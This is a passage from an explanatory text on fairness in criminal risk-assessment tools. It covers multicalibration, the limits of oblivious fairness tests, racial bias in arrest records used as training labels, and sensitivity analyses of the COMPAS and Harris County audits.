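Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a compromise called multicalibration. It requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap and groups that have nothing to do with race. The collection contains groups that are reasonably large and that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four traits. For every group *C* in the collection and every score *s* that enough of its members receive,

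|P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, person in *C*) − *s*| ≤ *α*

where *α* is the permitted error.

To build such a score, a developer can start with any existing one and look for a group in which people with a certain score reoffend much more or less often than the score implies. The developer moves those people's scores towards their actual reoffending rate and searches again. Each correction reduces the mean squared error, so the process eventually stops. The final score is at least as accurate as the original, which is an advantage over many other fairness requirements.

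Multicalibration would prevent the redlining of Eastside, because a simple rule can pick out the 250 Eastside defendants without a criminal record, who have a score of 35 per cent although only 10 per cent of them reoffend. But an auditor needs the criminal records to find this error, so a designer who deletes them from the data prevents the auditor from identifying the group.

Multicalibration can require many cases. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*³, where *ε* is the permitted average error, compared with 1/*ε*² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. This applies when the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, the number of cases needed stays roughly proportional to 1/*ε*². *The Sample Complexity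 of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring how far an existing score is from multicalibration can take more computation than building a multicalibrated score, so auditors may have a harder task than developers.

Hu replies that multicalibration helps only as far as it comes close to solving the reference class problem. An imperfect score will still be miscalibrated for some groups, and one of them may be the right group for Emily. This is true, but more testing can at least make rival scores disagree less. If one tool gives a large group of people scores at least 20 points higher than another tool does, the group's actual rate of reoffending must be at least 10 points away from one tool's average, so a developer can find and correct the error. After enough of these corrections, the two tools will rarely disagree by much, even though neither can establish Emily's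 own risk.

### Two towns with the same data

Even more thorough testing of scores and outcomes may not reveal what caused the scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a test "oblivious" if it uses only people's groups, outcomes and scores or predictions. Demographic parity, error rate balance, predictive parity and calibration by race are all oblivious. They proved that two situations can produce identical data for such tests even though the scores have very different causes. Their proof uses continuous scores, but a simpler example with two towns makes the same point.

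Each town has two racial groups of 90 defendants. In both towns, the scores and outcomes are:

| Score | Group 1 (reoffend) | Group 2 (reoffend) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 (40) | 0 |
| 50% | 40 (20) | 40 (20) |
| 20% | 0 | 50 (10) |

The first town's tool uses race and criminal record. In group 1, people with a record get a score of 80 per cent and people without one get 50 per cent. In group 2, the scores are 50 and 20 per cent. Being in group 1 therefore adds 30 percentage points, as much as having a criminal record.

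The second town's tool scores people on their housing and does not use race. Homeless people get a score of 80 per cent, people in temporary housing 50 per cent and people with a permanent home 20 per cent. In this town, housing directly affects whether people reoffend, and group 1 has a higher reoffending rate only because its members have worse housing.

The table is the same for both towns, so if one tool passes an oblivious test, the other must pass it too. Yet many people would call the first tool racial profiling and find the second less objectionable.

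Equalising error rates between groups can also remove discrimination in one town and introduce it in the other. In the first town, a developer could stop using race and label everyone with a criminal record high risk. The false positive and false negative rates would then both be 33 per cent in each group. In the second town, the developer could get the same rates by labelling all homeless people high risk, along with everyone in group 2 who lives in temporary housing. People in temporary housing have the same risk in both groups, but only those in group 2 would get the high-risk label.

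Hardt and colleagues compare this kind of adjustment to affirmative action. They consider it reasonable because it moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker and gives the decision maker a reason to build a better model. However, a reader cannot tell from equal error rates alone which kind of change the developer has made.

Even data on the inputs may not distinguish the two towns. Suppose both towns record housing and criminal history, and in both towns everyone in group 1 with a criminal record is homeless, everyone in group 2 without one has a permanent home, and everyone else is in temporary housing. A formula based on race and criminal record then gives every person the same score as a formula based on housing. The data on race, inputs, scores and outcomes are identical in the two towns.

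Reading the code would show which formula each town uses, but not what causes people to reoffend. Housing homeless people would reduce reoffending in the second town but not in the first. To discover that, someone would have to try it or have other evidence about how housing affects crime. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat their own metric as a way to find possible problems to investigate, and say that neither passing nor failing it proves whether a tool is fair.

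### What a passed test establishes

Passing a fairness test can still rule out particular faults. If a large study finds that a score is calibrated by race, the tool does not have the calibration faults that reviewers found in PATTERN. If its false positive rates are equal across races, it does not have a gap like the one ProPublica found in COMPAS. These findings are useful, but they describe the groups, the population and, for error rates, the threshold in the study, and may not hold elsewhere. Stewart gives small examples in which only a perfect score could be calibrated by both race and sex, so an imperfect tool might pass with one year's defendants and be unable to pass with the next year's.

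To go further, an auditor needs to know how the tool works and what information its developers left out. One useful check is to build a model from all the available data and see whether it separates high-risk from low-risk people in some group much better than the tool does. In Eastside, this check would show that the court was detaining 250 people whose risk was only 10 per cent.

Better crime records would not remove the need for such checks. Even if its data recorded every new crime and the correct offender, a court could still redline Eastside, miss the error for Black women or confuse the two towns.

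## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Most crime-prediction tools learn from arrests because nobody has a list of who committed which crimes. Mayson points out in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that most crimes go unreported, that some reports are false, and that reports often don't identify the offender. Even when police know about a crime, they often arrest nobody. In 2017 American police made an arrest for 46 per cent of the violent offences and 18 per cent of the property offences they recorded.

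### The steps from crime to label

Before police can make an arrest, they have to learn of the crime. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which summarises a national survey of crime victims, police learned of 73 per cent of robberies, 69 per cent of aggravated assaults, 40 per cent of simple assaults and 24 per cent of rapes and sexual assaults in 2024. Hardly anyone reports drug possession or driving under the influence, so officers discover these offences through patrols, stops and searches. Race can affect which crimes police learn of in both cases, because victims differ in how readily they call the police, and officers choose where to patrol and whom to stop.

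An officer who finds an offender can make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or give an informal warning, as Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. A warning usually leaves no record. If officers warn White people in situations where they would arrest Black people, those White offenders look the same in the data as people who did nothing.

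Prosecutors then decide whether to file charges, and courts decide whether to convict. A label based on convictions, like the one the Bureau of Prisons has explored for PATTERN, leaves out arrests that don't end in conviction. But it adds two more decisions that could differ by race, and it still misses crimes that never led to an arrest. The criminal records that tools use as inputs have the same gaps.

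### Arrest rates and offending rates

A group's arrest rate depends on how many of its members offend and on how likely police are to arrest them:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence) + P(no offence) × P(arrest | no offence)

The last product covers false arrests. Suppose for now that there are none, and that nobody offends more than once. Two cities could then have the same arrest rates for different reasons:

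| | Share who offend | Share of offenders whom police arrest | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city, group 1 | 30% | 1/2 | 15% |
| First city, group 2 | 30% | 1/3 | 10% |
| Second city, group 1 | 30% | 1/2 | 15% |
| Second city, group 2 | 20% | 1/2 | 10% |

A model that predicts arrests correctly will give group 1 an average score of 15 per cent and group 2 an average of 10 per cent in both cities. In the second city, group 1 is one and a half times as likely as group 2 to offend. In the first city, the two groups offend at the same rate, so the scores are accurate for arrests but not for offending.

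Someone who knew the chance of arrest for each crime, shown in the third column, could correct the error. Zilka and colleagues estimate the number of crimes by dividing arrests by this chance. In the first city, 15 per cent divided by a half and 10 per cent divided by a third both give 30 per cent. But the chance of arrest has to come from a source other than arrest records.

False arrests distort arrest records most when few people offend. If 5 per cent of a group offend, and police arrest half of them and wrongly arrest 1 per cent of everyone else, more than a quarter of the people arrested are innocent.

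Repeat offending also changes the picture. If police have a chance *q* of making an arrest for each offence, and the chances are independent, someone who commits *n* offences has at least one arrest with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose *q*, the chance that an offence leads to arrest, is 10 per cent in one group and 5 per cent in another. People who offend once are then twice as likely to be arrested in the first group. Among people who offend 20 times, the chance of at least one arrest is 88 per cent in the first group and 64 per cent in the second, so the relative gap is much smaller. A label such as "any arrest within two years" can therefore distort relative comparisons between the groups more for occasional offenders than for frequent ones.

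### Drug offences

For marijuana, researchers can compare police records with what people say about their own use. Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) did this in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*. They took incidents from 2017 to 2019 from the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), in which police agencies send the FBI details of each crime they record. They estimated use from a national survey on drugs and health. For each race and county, they divided the rate of recorded incidents, *I*, by the rate of use, *C*, measured in days:

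*E* = *I* / *C*

The ratio of *E* for Black people to *E* for White people would be 1 if a day of marijuana use were equally likely to lead to a police record for both groups. The ratio was above 2 in 1,494 of 2,083 counties (72 per cent) and above 5 in 734. It was below 0.8 in only 38. Many county estimates are imprecise, but in 1,118 counties even the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was above 2.

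Some of the gap may come from how often and where people buy marijuana. Among male users aged 18 to 25 with incomes above the poverty line, Black men bought it on an average of 10 days a month and White men on 7. Thirty-five per cent of the Black men bought it in public, compared with 20 per cent of the White men. When Butcher and colleagues replaced days of use with days of buying in public, the number of counties with a ratio above 2 fell from 1,494 to 574, and 372 counties had a ratio below 0.8.

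This would explain part of the disparity without any officer treating Black users more harshly, since people who buy on the street are easier to catch. But arrests are a biased measure of drug use whether or not the police discriminate. If two people use marijuana equally often and police arrest only the one who buys it outdoors, a tool trained on arrests will rate that person as the greater risk.

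People under-report their drug use in the survey, and Black respondents may do so more than White ones, though Butcher and colleagues think the likely difference is too small to explain the disparities. The survey also does not measure how often people carry marijuana, which matters because most of the recorded incidents are for possession.

Similar gaps appear for other offences that police discover themselves. Zilka and colleagues used the same survey to estimate arrest rates for people who admitted using drugs, selling drugs or driving under the influence, and found that police were more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic men than White men. Butcher and colleagues estimate that enforcement against driving under the influence was more than twice as high for Black people in 73 per cent of counties. Yet Mayson lists this offence as one of only three categories in which the national arrest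 rate for Black people was less than twice the White rate in 2017. Both findings can be true if Black people drive under the influence less often.

Legalisation has reduced marijuana arrests but not the relative disparity between Black and White people. Butcher and colleagues found that this disparity grew faster between 2010 and 2019 in states that legalised the drug than in those that did not. In California, where voters legalised it in 2016, Black people were 6.4 times as likely as White people to be arrested for marijuana crimes in 2025, up from 5.2 times in 2024, according to NORML's *Racial Disparity in Marijuana Arrests* (2026).

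NORML campaigns for legalisation, and its ratio compares arrests with population, not with marijuana use. The ratio may also fluctuate from year to year as arrests become rarer. California had only 399 felony marijuana arrests in 2025, 114 of them of Black people, according to California NORML's *Blacks and Latinos Disproportionately Arrested for Cannabis Crimes in California* (2026). Nationally, though, marijuana arrests are still common enough to affect a label that counts any arrest. Nearly one in four drug arrests is for marijuana possession, according to FBI figures that NORML published in August 2026.

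### Speeding and traffic stops

Speeding is one of the few offences that researchers can measure without relying on police, victims or offenders. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) compared speeds recorded on about 25 million trips in ten American cities with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. The share of driving time spent well above the limit was almost unrelated to the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. But after adjustment for driving, an area where 75 per cent of residents were non-White had about 20 per cent more speeding stops, on average, than an area where 75 per cent were White.

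Individual cities differ widely from the average. The estimates for Mesa, Arizona, imply nearly three times as many stops in the mostly non-White area, while those for Houston imply about 45 per cent fewer. In each city, more than half of the speeding stops took place in neighbourhoods with a tenth of the population, so a decision about where to park a patrol car could create a racial disparity in either direction.

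Cai and colleagues had data on where people were speeding but not on each driver's race. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses data on both for 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to get a speeding citation than White drivers travelling at the same speed. This is probably the most direct evidence that police treat the same conduct differently depending on race, although the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago cautions that the result may not hold for other drivers or other states.

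*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024) used mobile phone locations to estimate the racial makeup of drivers on particular roads in Chicago, then compared it with speed camera tickets and police stops. On a road where half the drivers were White, White drivers accounted for just under half of the camera tickets but less than a fifth of the police stops, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*.

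The two figures cover somewhat different conduct. Cameras catch speeding, which accounted for only 3 per cent of police traffic stops in the Chicago data that Cai and colleagues used. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains that the researchers also had to guess the race of ticketed drivers from the neighbourhoods to which the city posted the tickets.

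Risk tools rarely count a speeding ticket as reoffending. A traffic stop can still lead to a drug arrest that does count, because it gives an officer an opportunity to search the car, and police usually have to search someone to find drugs. The FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System does not record what led to a search, so its data cannot be used to count how many marijuana arrests began with a traffic stop.

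### Violent crime

Many researchers think arrests for violence are a fairer label, partly because officers have less discretion about whether to make them. Victims also usually see the offender, which gives researchers a source of information on race that does not depend on the police. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared victims' descriptions with arrests for rape, robbery and assault:

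| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders whom victims described | 29% | 52% |
| Offenders in incidents that police heard about | 35% | 48% |
| People whom police arrested | 33% | 46% |

(The remaining offenders were Hispanic or belonged to other groups.)

Between the second and third rows, the Black and White shares both fall by about 5 per cent, so there is no sign that police were more likely to arrest Black offenders once they knew of a crime. The difference arises between the first and second rows, because crimes by Black offenders were about 30 per cent more likely to reach the police than crimes by White offenders. The type of crime probably explains some of this gap. Victims described 51 per cent of robbers but only 23 per cent of people who committed simple assaults as Black, and people report robberies much more often. The survey is a sample, and the difference between the Black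 share of offenders and the Black share of arrests was not statistically significant.

The survey depends on victims' perceptions, and in 14 per cent of incidents they did not report the offender's race or ethnicity. Hispanic people made up 14 per cent of the offenders whom victims described and 18 per cent of those arrested, but ethnicity is especially uncertain because victims often could not say whether an offender was Hispanic.

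Matching national shares can also hide differences between places. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both either Black or White. Police arrested White offenders more often for every type of crime, though the gaps for murder and rape were small:

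| Share of incidents that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Most of the gap in assault arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of simple-assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26 per cent of cases. In Nashville, where 57 per cent were Black, police made an arrest in 54 per cent of cases. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 per cent of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

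Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why arrest rates are lower where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black people, who are the victims in most violent crimes by Black offenders. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because they include almost nothing about how hard officers tried or whether witnesses cooperated. Police departments may also record crimes differently. A department that leaves out incidents without an arrest will appear to have a high arrest rate.

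Adjusting for the details of incidents does not settle whether race affects arrest either. After adjusting for the victim's injuries, the presence of weapons and many other factors, Fogliato and colleagues found that White robbers had about 27 per cent higher odds of arrest than Black robbers, while the difference for assaults almost disappeared. But the estimates changed with the sample. In simple assaults on Black victims, for example, White offenders were somewhat less likely to be arrested. Fogliato and colleagues also describe a study by Lantz and Wenger of crimes that Black and White people committed together, in which the Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested. Unlike most other comparisons, this one holds the crime and the police department constant.

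The differences between cities are a problem for a risk tool even if every officer ignores race. Suppose two men, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 30 per cent chance of committing a simple assault. At the arrest rates above, the chance that police arrest him for it is 8 per cent for the man in Memphis and 16 per cent for the man in Nashville. A statewide tool trained on such arrests would tend to understate the risk of people who resemble Memphis offenders, most of whom are Black. This label bias would run in the opposite direction from the bias in drug arrests.

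### Different enforcement or different offending

Mayson distinguishes two explanations for racial gaps in arrests. Police may be more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, or the groups may commit a given crime at different rates. People on both sides of the debate about risk tools often assume one explanation without saying so. The evidence supports both, and how much each contributes depends on the crime.

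Racial gaps in arrests appear to reflect gaps in offending much more closely for robbery than for marijuana. In 2017 the arrest rate for robbery was about seven times as high for Black people as for White people. Victims' descriptions in Beck's data imply that Black people committed robbery at about eight times the per capita rate of White people. The comparison is rough because the two figures treat Hispanic people differently, but it suggests that unequal enforcement explains little of the gap in robbery arrests. For marijuana, Mayson reports that Black and White people use the drug at about the same rate, so differences in use cannot explain why the arrest rate is several times as high for Black people.

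Mayson attributes differences in offending to poverty, segregation and unequal opportunity, so they do not show that one group is more criminal by nature. Mayson also notes that White men commit a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. The choice of crimes to predict therefore affects which group looks riskier.

Police in a single city can also enforce the law too much for one crime and too little for another. The US Justice Department found that Memphis police cited or arrested Black adults for marijuana possession at 5.2 times the rate for White adults between 2018 and 2023, according to NORML. In the earlier data, Memphis police made arrests in only a quarter of simple assaults.

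A label that combines all arrests can hide both problems. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 200 commit a drug offence and 100 others commit an assault. In group 1, police arrest 10 per cent of the drug offenders and 30 per cent of the people who commit assaults. In group 2, they arrest 5 per cent and 40 per cent. Both groups have 50 arrests, so an auditor who checked only the total would find equal base rates. But police arrest drug offenders in group 1 at twice the rate of those in group 2, and people who commit assaults at three-quarters of the rate.

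The distinction between Mayson's two explanations can be hard to apply. Butcher and colleagues describe a dispute over drug arrests in Seattle, where a 2006 study concluded that race-neutral factors could not explain the racial disparities. A later study attributed the disparities to police sending more officers to areas with more crime, where they came across more people from minorities. If the later study is right, police chose where to patrol for reasons unrelated to race, but drug users in heavily patrolled areas were still more likely to be arrested than drug users elsewhere. Arrest records would overstate drug use in those areas, and the error could persist if police used the records to plan later patrols.

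The largest gap in the evidence is property crime. Burglary victims seldom see who broke in, thieves have little reason to confess in surveys, and police make an arrest in fewer than one in five recorded cases. More complete police data will not close this gap, because police do not know who committed the burglaries they have not solved. Agencies covering 96 per cent of the US population already took part in the FBI's crime statistics for 2025, according to its *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). For most property crime, then, nobody knows how far arrests misstate racial differences in offending, or in which direction.

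## Checking a score for bias when the outcome data are biased

Auditors usually check a risk score against rearrests, and developers train most models to predict rearrests too. If police are more likely to arrest reoffenders from one group than from another, both sets of data contain the same error. A score can then pass every standard test and still be unfair as a prediction of reoffending.

Suppose a tool labels 100 people high risk and 100 people low risk in each of two groups. Police arrest every reoffender in group 1 but only three in four in group 2.

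| | Either group, counting new arrests | Group 1, counting new crimes | Group 2, counting new crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk people with the outcome | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Low-risk people with the outcome | 15 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Base rate | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

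The arrest records of the two groups are identical, so by those records the tool has demographic parity, predictive parity and equal error rates. But people in group 1 who will not reoffend are 1.6 times as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group 2. People labelled high-risk have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in group 1 and an 80 per cent chance in group 2. The false negative rate calculated from arrests is correct only because police miss the same share of reoffenders among people labelled high-risk as among those labelled low-risk.

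Calibration has the same weakness. Suppose a score of 30 per cent matches the arrest rate in both groups, and there are no false arrests. If police arrest 60 per cent of the reoffenders with that score in one group and 40 per cent in the other, people with that score have a 50 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 75 per cent chance in the second.

According to ProPublica, Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the COMPAS recidivism score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense", but the reporters had to count new arrests instead. They took the criminal records from Broward County's court clerk, so an arrest elsewhere would probably not appear. They also found errors in matching people to their records in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases.

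### Hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data

An auditor who cannot observe reoffending can still calculate how much of it the records would have to miss before the audit's conclusion changed. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) shows how to do this for the main fairness metrics. The method, called sensitivity analysis, comes from studies of cause and effect, where researchers often report how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to cancel their result.

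A hidden reoffender is someone who commits a new crime but has no new arrest on record. The analysis depends on *α*, the share of all people in a group who are hidden reoffenders, so the group's true reoffence rate is its recorded rate plus *α*. To simplify the mathematics, the paper assumes that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete. The second assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because one can also read *α* as the additional share of hidden reoffenders among White defendants compared with Black defendants.

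Even when *α* is known, the true error rates depend on which scores the hidden reoffenders received. The two extremes, in which all of them had low scores or all of them had high ones, give the bounds. Write *m* for the share of the group that had a low score and a new arrest, and *r* for the share that had a new arrest. Then

*m* / (*r* + *α*) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (*m* + *α*) / (*r* + *α*)

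In ProPublica's data, 966 of the 2,454 White defendants had a new arrest, and COMPAS had given 461 of those a low score. The recorded reoffending rates were 39 per cent for White defendants and 51 per cent for Black defendants. For the White rate to be 51 per cent too, another 296 White defendants, or 12 per cent, would have to have reoffended without an arrest, making 1,262 White reoffenders in all. If all 296 had medium or high scores, 461 of the 1,262, or 37 per cent, had low scores. If all 296 had low scores, the figure was 757, or 60 per cent. Among Black reoffenders it was 28 per cent, so the two groups' figures would differ however the 296 were scored.

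The other bounds follow from the same counts. In the table, "high" again means a medium or high COMPAS score.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, as recorded | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if all 296 had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, if all 296 had high scores | 4% | 37% | 94% |
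| White, if the 296 scored like recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |

The racial gap in false positive rates is wider than ProPublica reported if at least 70 of the 296 hidden reoffenders had high scores, and the gap in false negative rates is wider if at most 154 did. So at least one gap is wider whatever the number, and both are wider if it is between 70 and 154. That range is also the most plausible, because 23 per cent of White defendants without a new arrest had high scores, compared with 52 per cent of those with one. If the share among hidden reoffenders was between those figures, between 70 and 154 of them had high scores.

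Fogliato and colleagues found that, for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the disparities in COMPAS's error rates would be larger if the groups reoffended equally often. COMPAS would still have given lower scores to White defendants, who on this assumption reoffended just as often. This undermines the common defence, drawn from the impossibility theorems, that COMPAS's unequal error rates were a by-product of unequal base rates and might disappear if those rates were equal.

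Predictive parity, the basis of Northpointe's defence, would also fail. If more than 33 of the 296 had high scores, a high score would mean a greater chance of reoffending for a White defendant than for a Black one. If 70 had high scores, the chance would be 67 per cent for a White defendant and 63 per cent for a Black one.

All of this assumes the 12 points, and nobody has shown that so many White reoffenders in Broward County escaped arrest. If that many did, White reoffenders would have been about three-quarters as likely as Black reoffenders to have at least one new arrest. Researchers have found a larger disparity for marijuana arrests in most counties, but the evidence on violent crime does not show a consistent gap in that direction. The exact numbers also depend on ProPublica's two-year file, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* showed that the recidivism rate in that file is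 too high.

If the missing arrests were mainly of Black defendants, the conclusion about predictive parity would reverse. Suppose 185 Black defendants, or 5 per cent, had reoffended without being arrested, and no White defendants had. Up to 71 per cent of Black defendants with high scores would then have reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of White ones, and COMPAS would have been too lenient on Black defendants. The gap in error rates would remain, because the false positive rate for Black defendants could not fall below 39 per cent.

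Records probably miss reoffenders in both groups. The bounds are still valid, since each group's bounds depend only on its own records and its own *α*, but the comparison becomes less certain. If 12 per cent of Black defendants were hidden reoffenders too, their false negative rate could be from 23 to 42 per cent, which overlaps the range of 37 to 60 per cent for White defendants. The rates could be equal only if most of the hidden Black reoffenders had low scores and most of the hidden White ones had high scores. Fogliato and colleagues consider such opposite patterns unlikely but not impossible, and conclude that an analyst has to state assumptions about both groups before saying which has the higher true error rate.

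### How little it takes to change an audit's result

Calibration tests are more sensitive than error rates to undetected reoffending. COMPAS passed the calibration test that Flores and colleagues used, which checks whether race helps to predict rearrest once the score is known. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS might fail this test if 4 per cent of White defendants had reoffended without being caught, depending on the scores of those who weren't caught. At about 7 per cent, which would mean that police missed around 15 per cent of White reoffenders, it might fail whatever those scores were.

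A second test, which compares rearrest rates at each of the ten scores separately, is even more sensitive to hidden reoffending. COMPAS passed it comfortably on the recorded data, but 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to make it fail. All 20 would have to be White defendants with a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races was already widest, so the number is less alarming than it looks. But if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden, the number would rise only to 30, spread over scores of 6, 7 and 8, which is still little more than 1 per cent of the White defendants in ProPublica's file. The errors ProPublica found in its own record matching affected nearly 4 per cent of cases, although not all of those errors would hide a reoffence.

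Measures of ranking also become uncertain. The AUC of COMPAS was about 0.69 for both races. If 5 per cent of White defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for White defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. At 12 per cent, the range is 0.51 to 0.84, from barely better than chance to very good. These bounds are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the hidden reoffenders all had the lowest possible scores or all had the highest. In simulations where the chance of getting caught rose or fell with a person's risk, hidden reoffenders had a mixture of scores.

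Biased records can also make a fair score fail a bias check. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from the records of people sentenced by Pennsylvania's courts between 2004 and 2006. It overestimated the risk of rearrest for White people compared with Black people, as the state sentencing commission's own tool appeared to do. But the miscalibration would disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 White people in the test data had reoffended without being rearrested, which would mean that the records missed only 6.9 per cent of White reoffenders. If the records missed many more, the tool could be underestimating White people's risk of reoffending. In that case, a developer who lowered White people's scores because of the audit would make the tool less fair.

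Which of these situations is real cannot be determined from arrest records. Fogliato and colleagues tried two published methods for estimating the share of reoffenders missing from the Broward County data. The first assumes that a defendant's recorded characteristics fully determine whether they reoffend. It estimated that the records missed about 55 per cent of White reoffenders and 43 per cent of Black ones. The second assumes only that some type of defendant is certain to reoffend, and its estimates were 12 to 18 per cent for White reoffenders and 7 to 12 per cent for Black ones. The researchers attribute the higher estimates for White defendants to assumptions that are unlikely to hold and models that predicted poorly, so they do not treat either set of figures as a finding about policing.

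### Four tools and simulated crimes in Houston's county

Estimating the size of the problem requires evidence from outside the arrest records. Zilka and colleagues did this in their 2023 study of arrest rates for Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. They used court records from 1992 to 2012 and scored a random sample of 10,000 people on four scales. Two were the PSA's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests. The others were the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3), which comes from England and Wales. All four have public scoring rules. The researchers could not include COMPAS because its formula is secret.

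They first matched Black and White people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. As one would expect of tools that rely on arrests and do not use race, the scores were nearly the same. They then added estimates of the crimes that had not led to an arrest and matched people on the total instead. The table gives the average amount by which Black people's scores exceeded those of matched White people, as a percentage of each tool's score range:

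| | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The paper summarises the change as an increase from 0.5–2.8 percentage points to 4.5–11.0. These figures are percentages of the score's range, not differences in the probability of a new arrest. The PSA's scale for new arrests runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1 per cent is about a third of a point. This is as if one Black person in three scored a full point higher than a White person with the same estimated offending. A gap of this size would matter mostly to people close to a threshold.

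The researchers simulated the unrecorded crimes in three steps. They first estimated how often a crime leads to an arrest, by race, sex and age. For drug offences and driving under the influence, they used the national survey on drugs and health. For assault, robbery, sexual offences and property crime, they used the national survey of victims, and included property crimes only when the victim could describe the offender.

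Next, they divided arrests by these rates. If a group has 1,000 drug arrests and one drug crime in 20 leads to an arrest, its members have committed about 20,000 drug crimes. People with no arrest record may have committed some of them, so a parameter *λ* sets the share that belongs to people in the data:

unrecorded crimes = *λ* × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests

In the main analysis *λ* is 1, which assigns all 19,000 unrecorded crimes to people with an arrest record. If *λ* were 0.3, the number would be 5,000.

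Finally, the researchers distributed the crimes at random within each group, with people who had more arrests for the same offence more likely to receive one. A second parameter, *ω*, controls how much those arrests count. In a group with an average of 19 unrecorded drug crimes per person, and with *ω* set to 1 as in the main analysis, someone with three drug arrests has a weight of 22, compared with 19 for someone with none. Arrests therefore have little effect on who receives the simulated drug crimes.

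Unequal arrest rates almost automatically produce the wider gap, because any tool that adds points for arrests gives higher scores to people whom police arrest more often for the same crimes. The study adds an estimate of how large this effect is in tools that courts and prisons use, and that estimate is only as reliable as the surveys and assumptions behind it.

Some of the assumptions matter little. Zilka and colleagues varied *λ* from 0.3 to 1 and *ω* from 1 to 10, and the gap between Black and White people depended more on the choice of tool than on either parameter. When they estimated *λ* from data instead of fixing it, the gaps were slightly smaller. *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the project, drew more cautious conclusions. It compared people with equal PSA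 scores and let *ω* go as high as 100. Among people with low scores, Black people were estimated to have committed fewer crimes than White people, but among those with high scores the results were mixed and depended strongly on *ω*.

The arrest rates are a bigger source of doubt. They are national figures, and enforcement differs so much between places that Harris County's rates could be quite different. To test this, the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. With the largest multiple, the gap on the PSA's scale for new arrests doubled to 14.2 points. They did not try a smaller disparity, because they wanted to show how much harm was possible. The test therefore does not show how far the gap would shrink if Harris County's police were more even-handed than the national average. The surveys rely on self-reports and victims' impressions, and they leave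 out people in prison.

For Hispanic people, matching on estimated crimes left a gap of less than one point on all four scales, but the results changed a lot with the parameters. The victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for Hispanic offenders, so the simulation used the rates for White people for everything except drug offences and driving under the influence. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the tools treat Hispanic people fairly.

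A risk tool is supposed to predict future crimes, so the gap shows bias in its predictions only if people with the same age, sex and history of offending are equally likely to offend again whatever their race. That assumption is reasonable, but the study could not test it without a record of later crimes that does not depend on arrests.

### What official reviews test against

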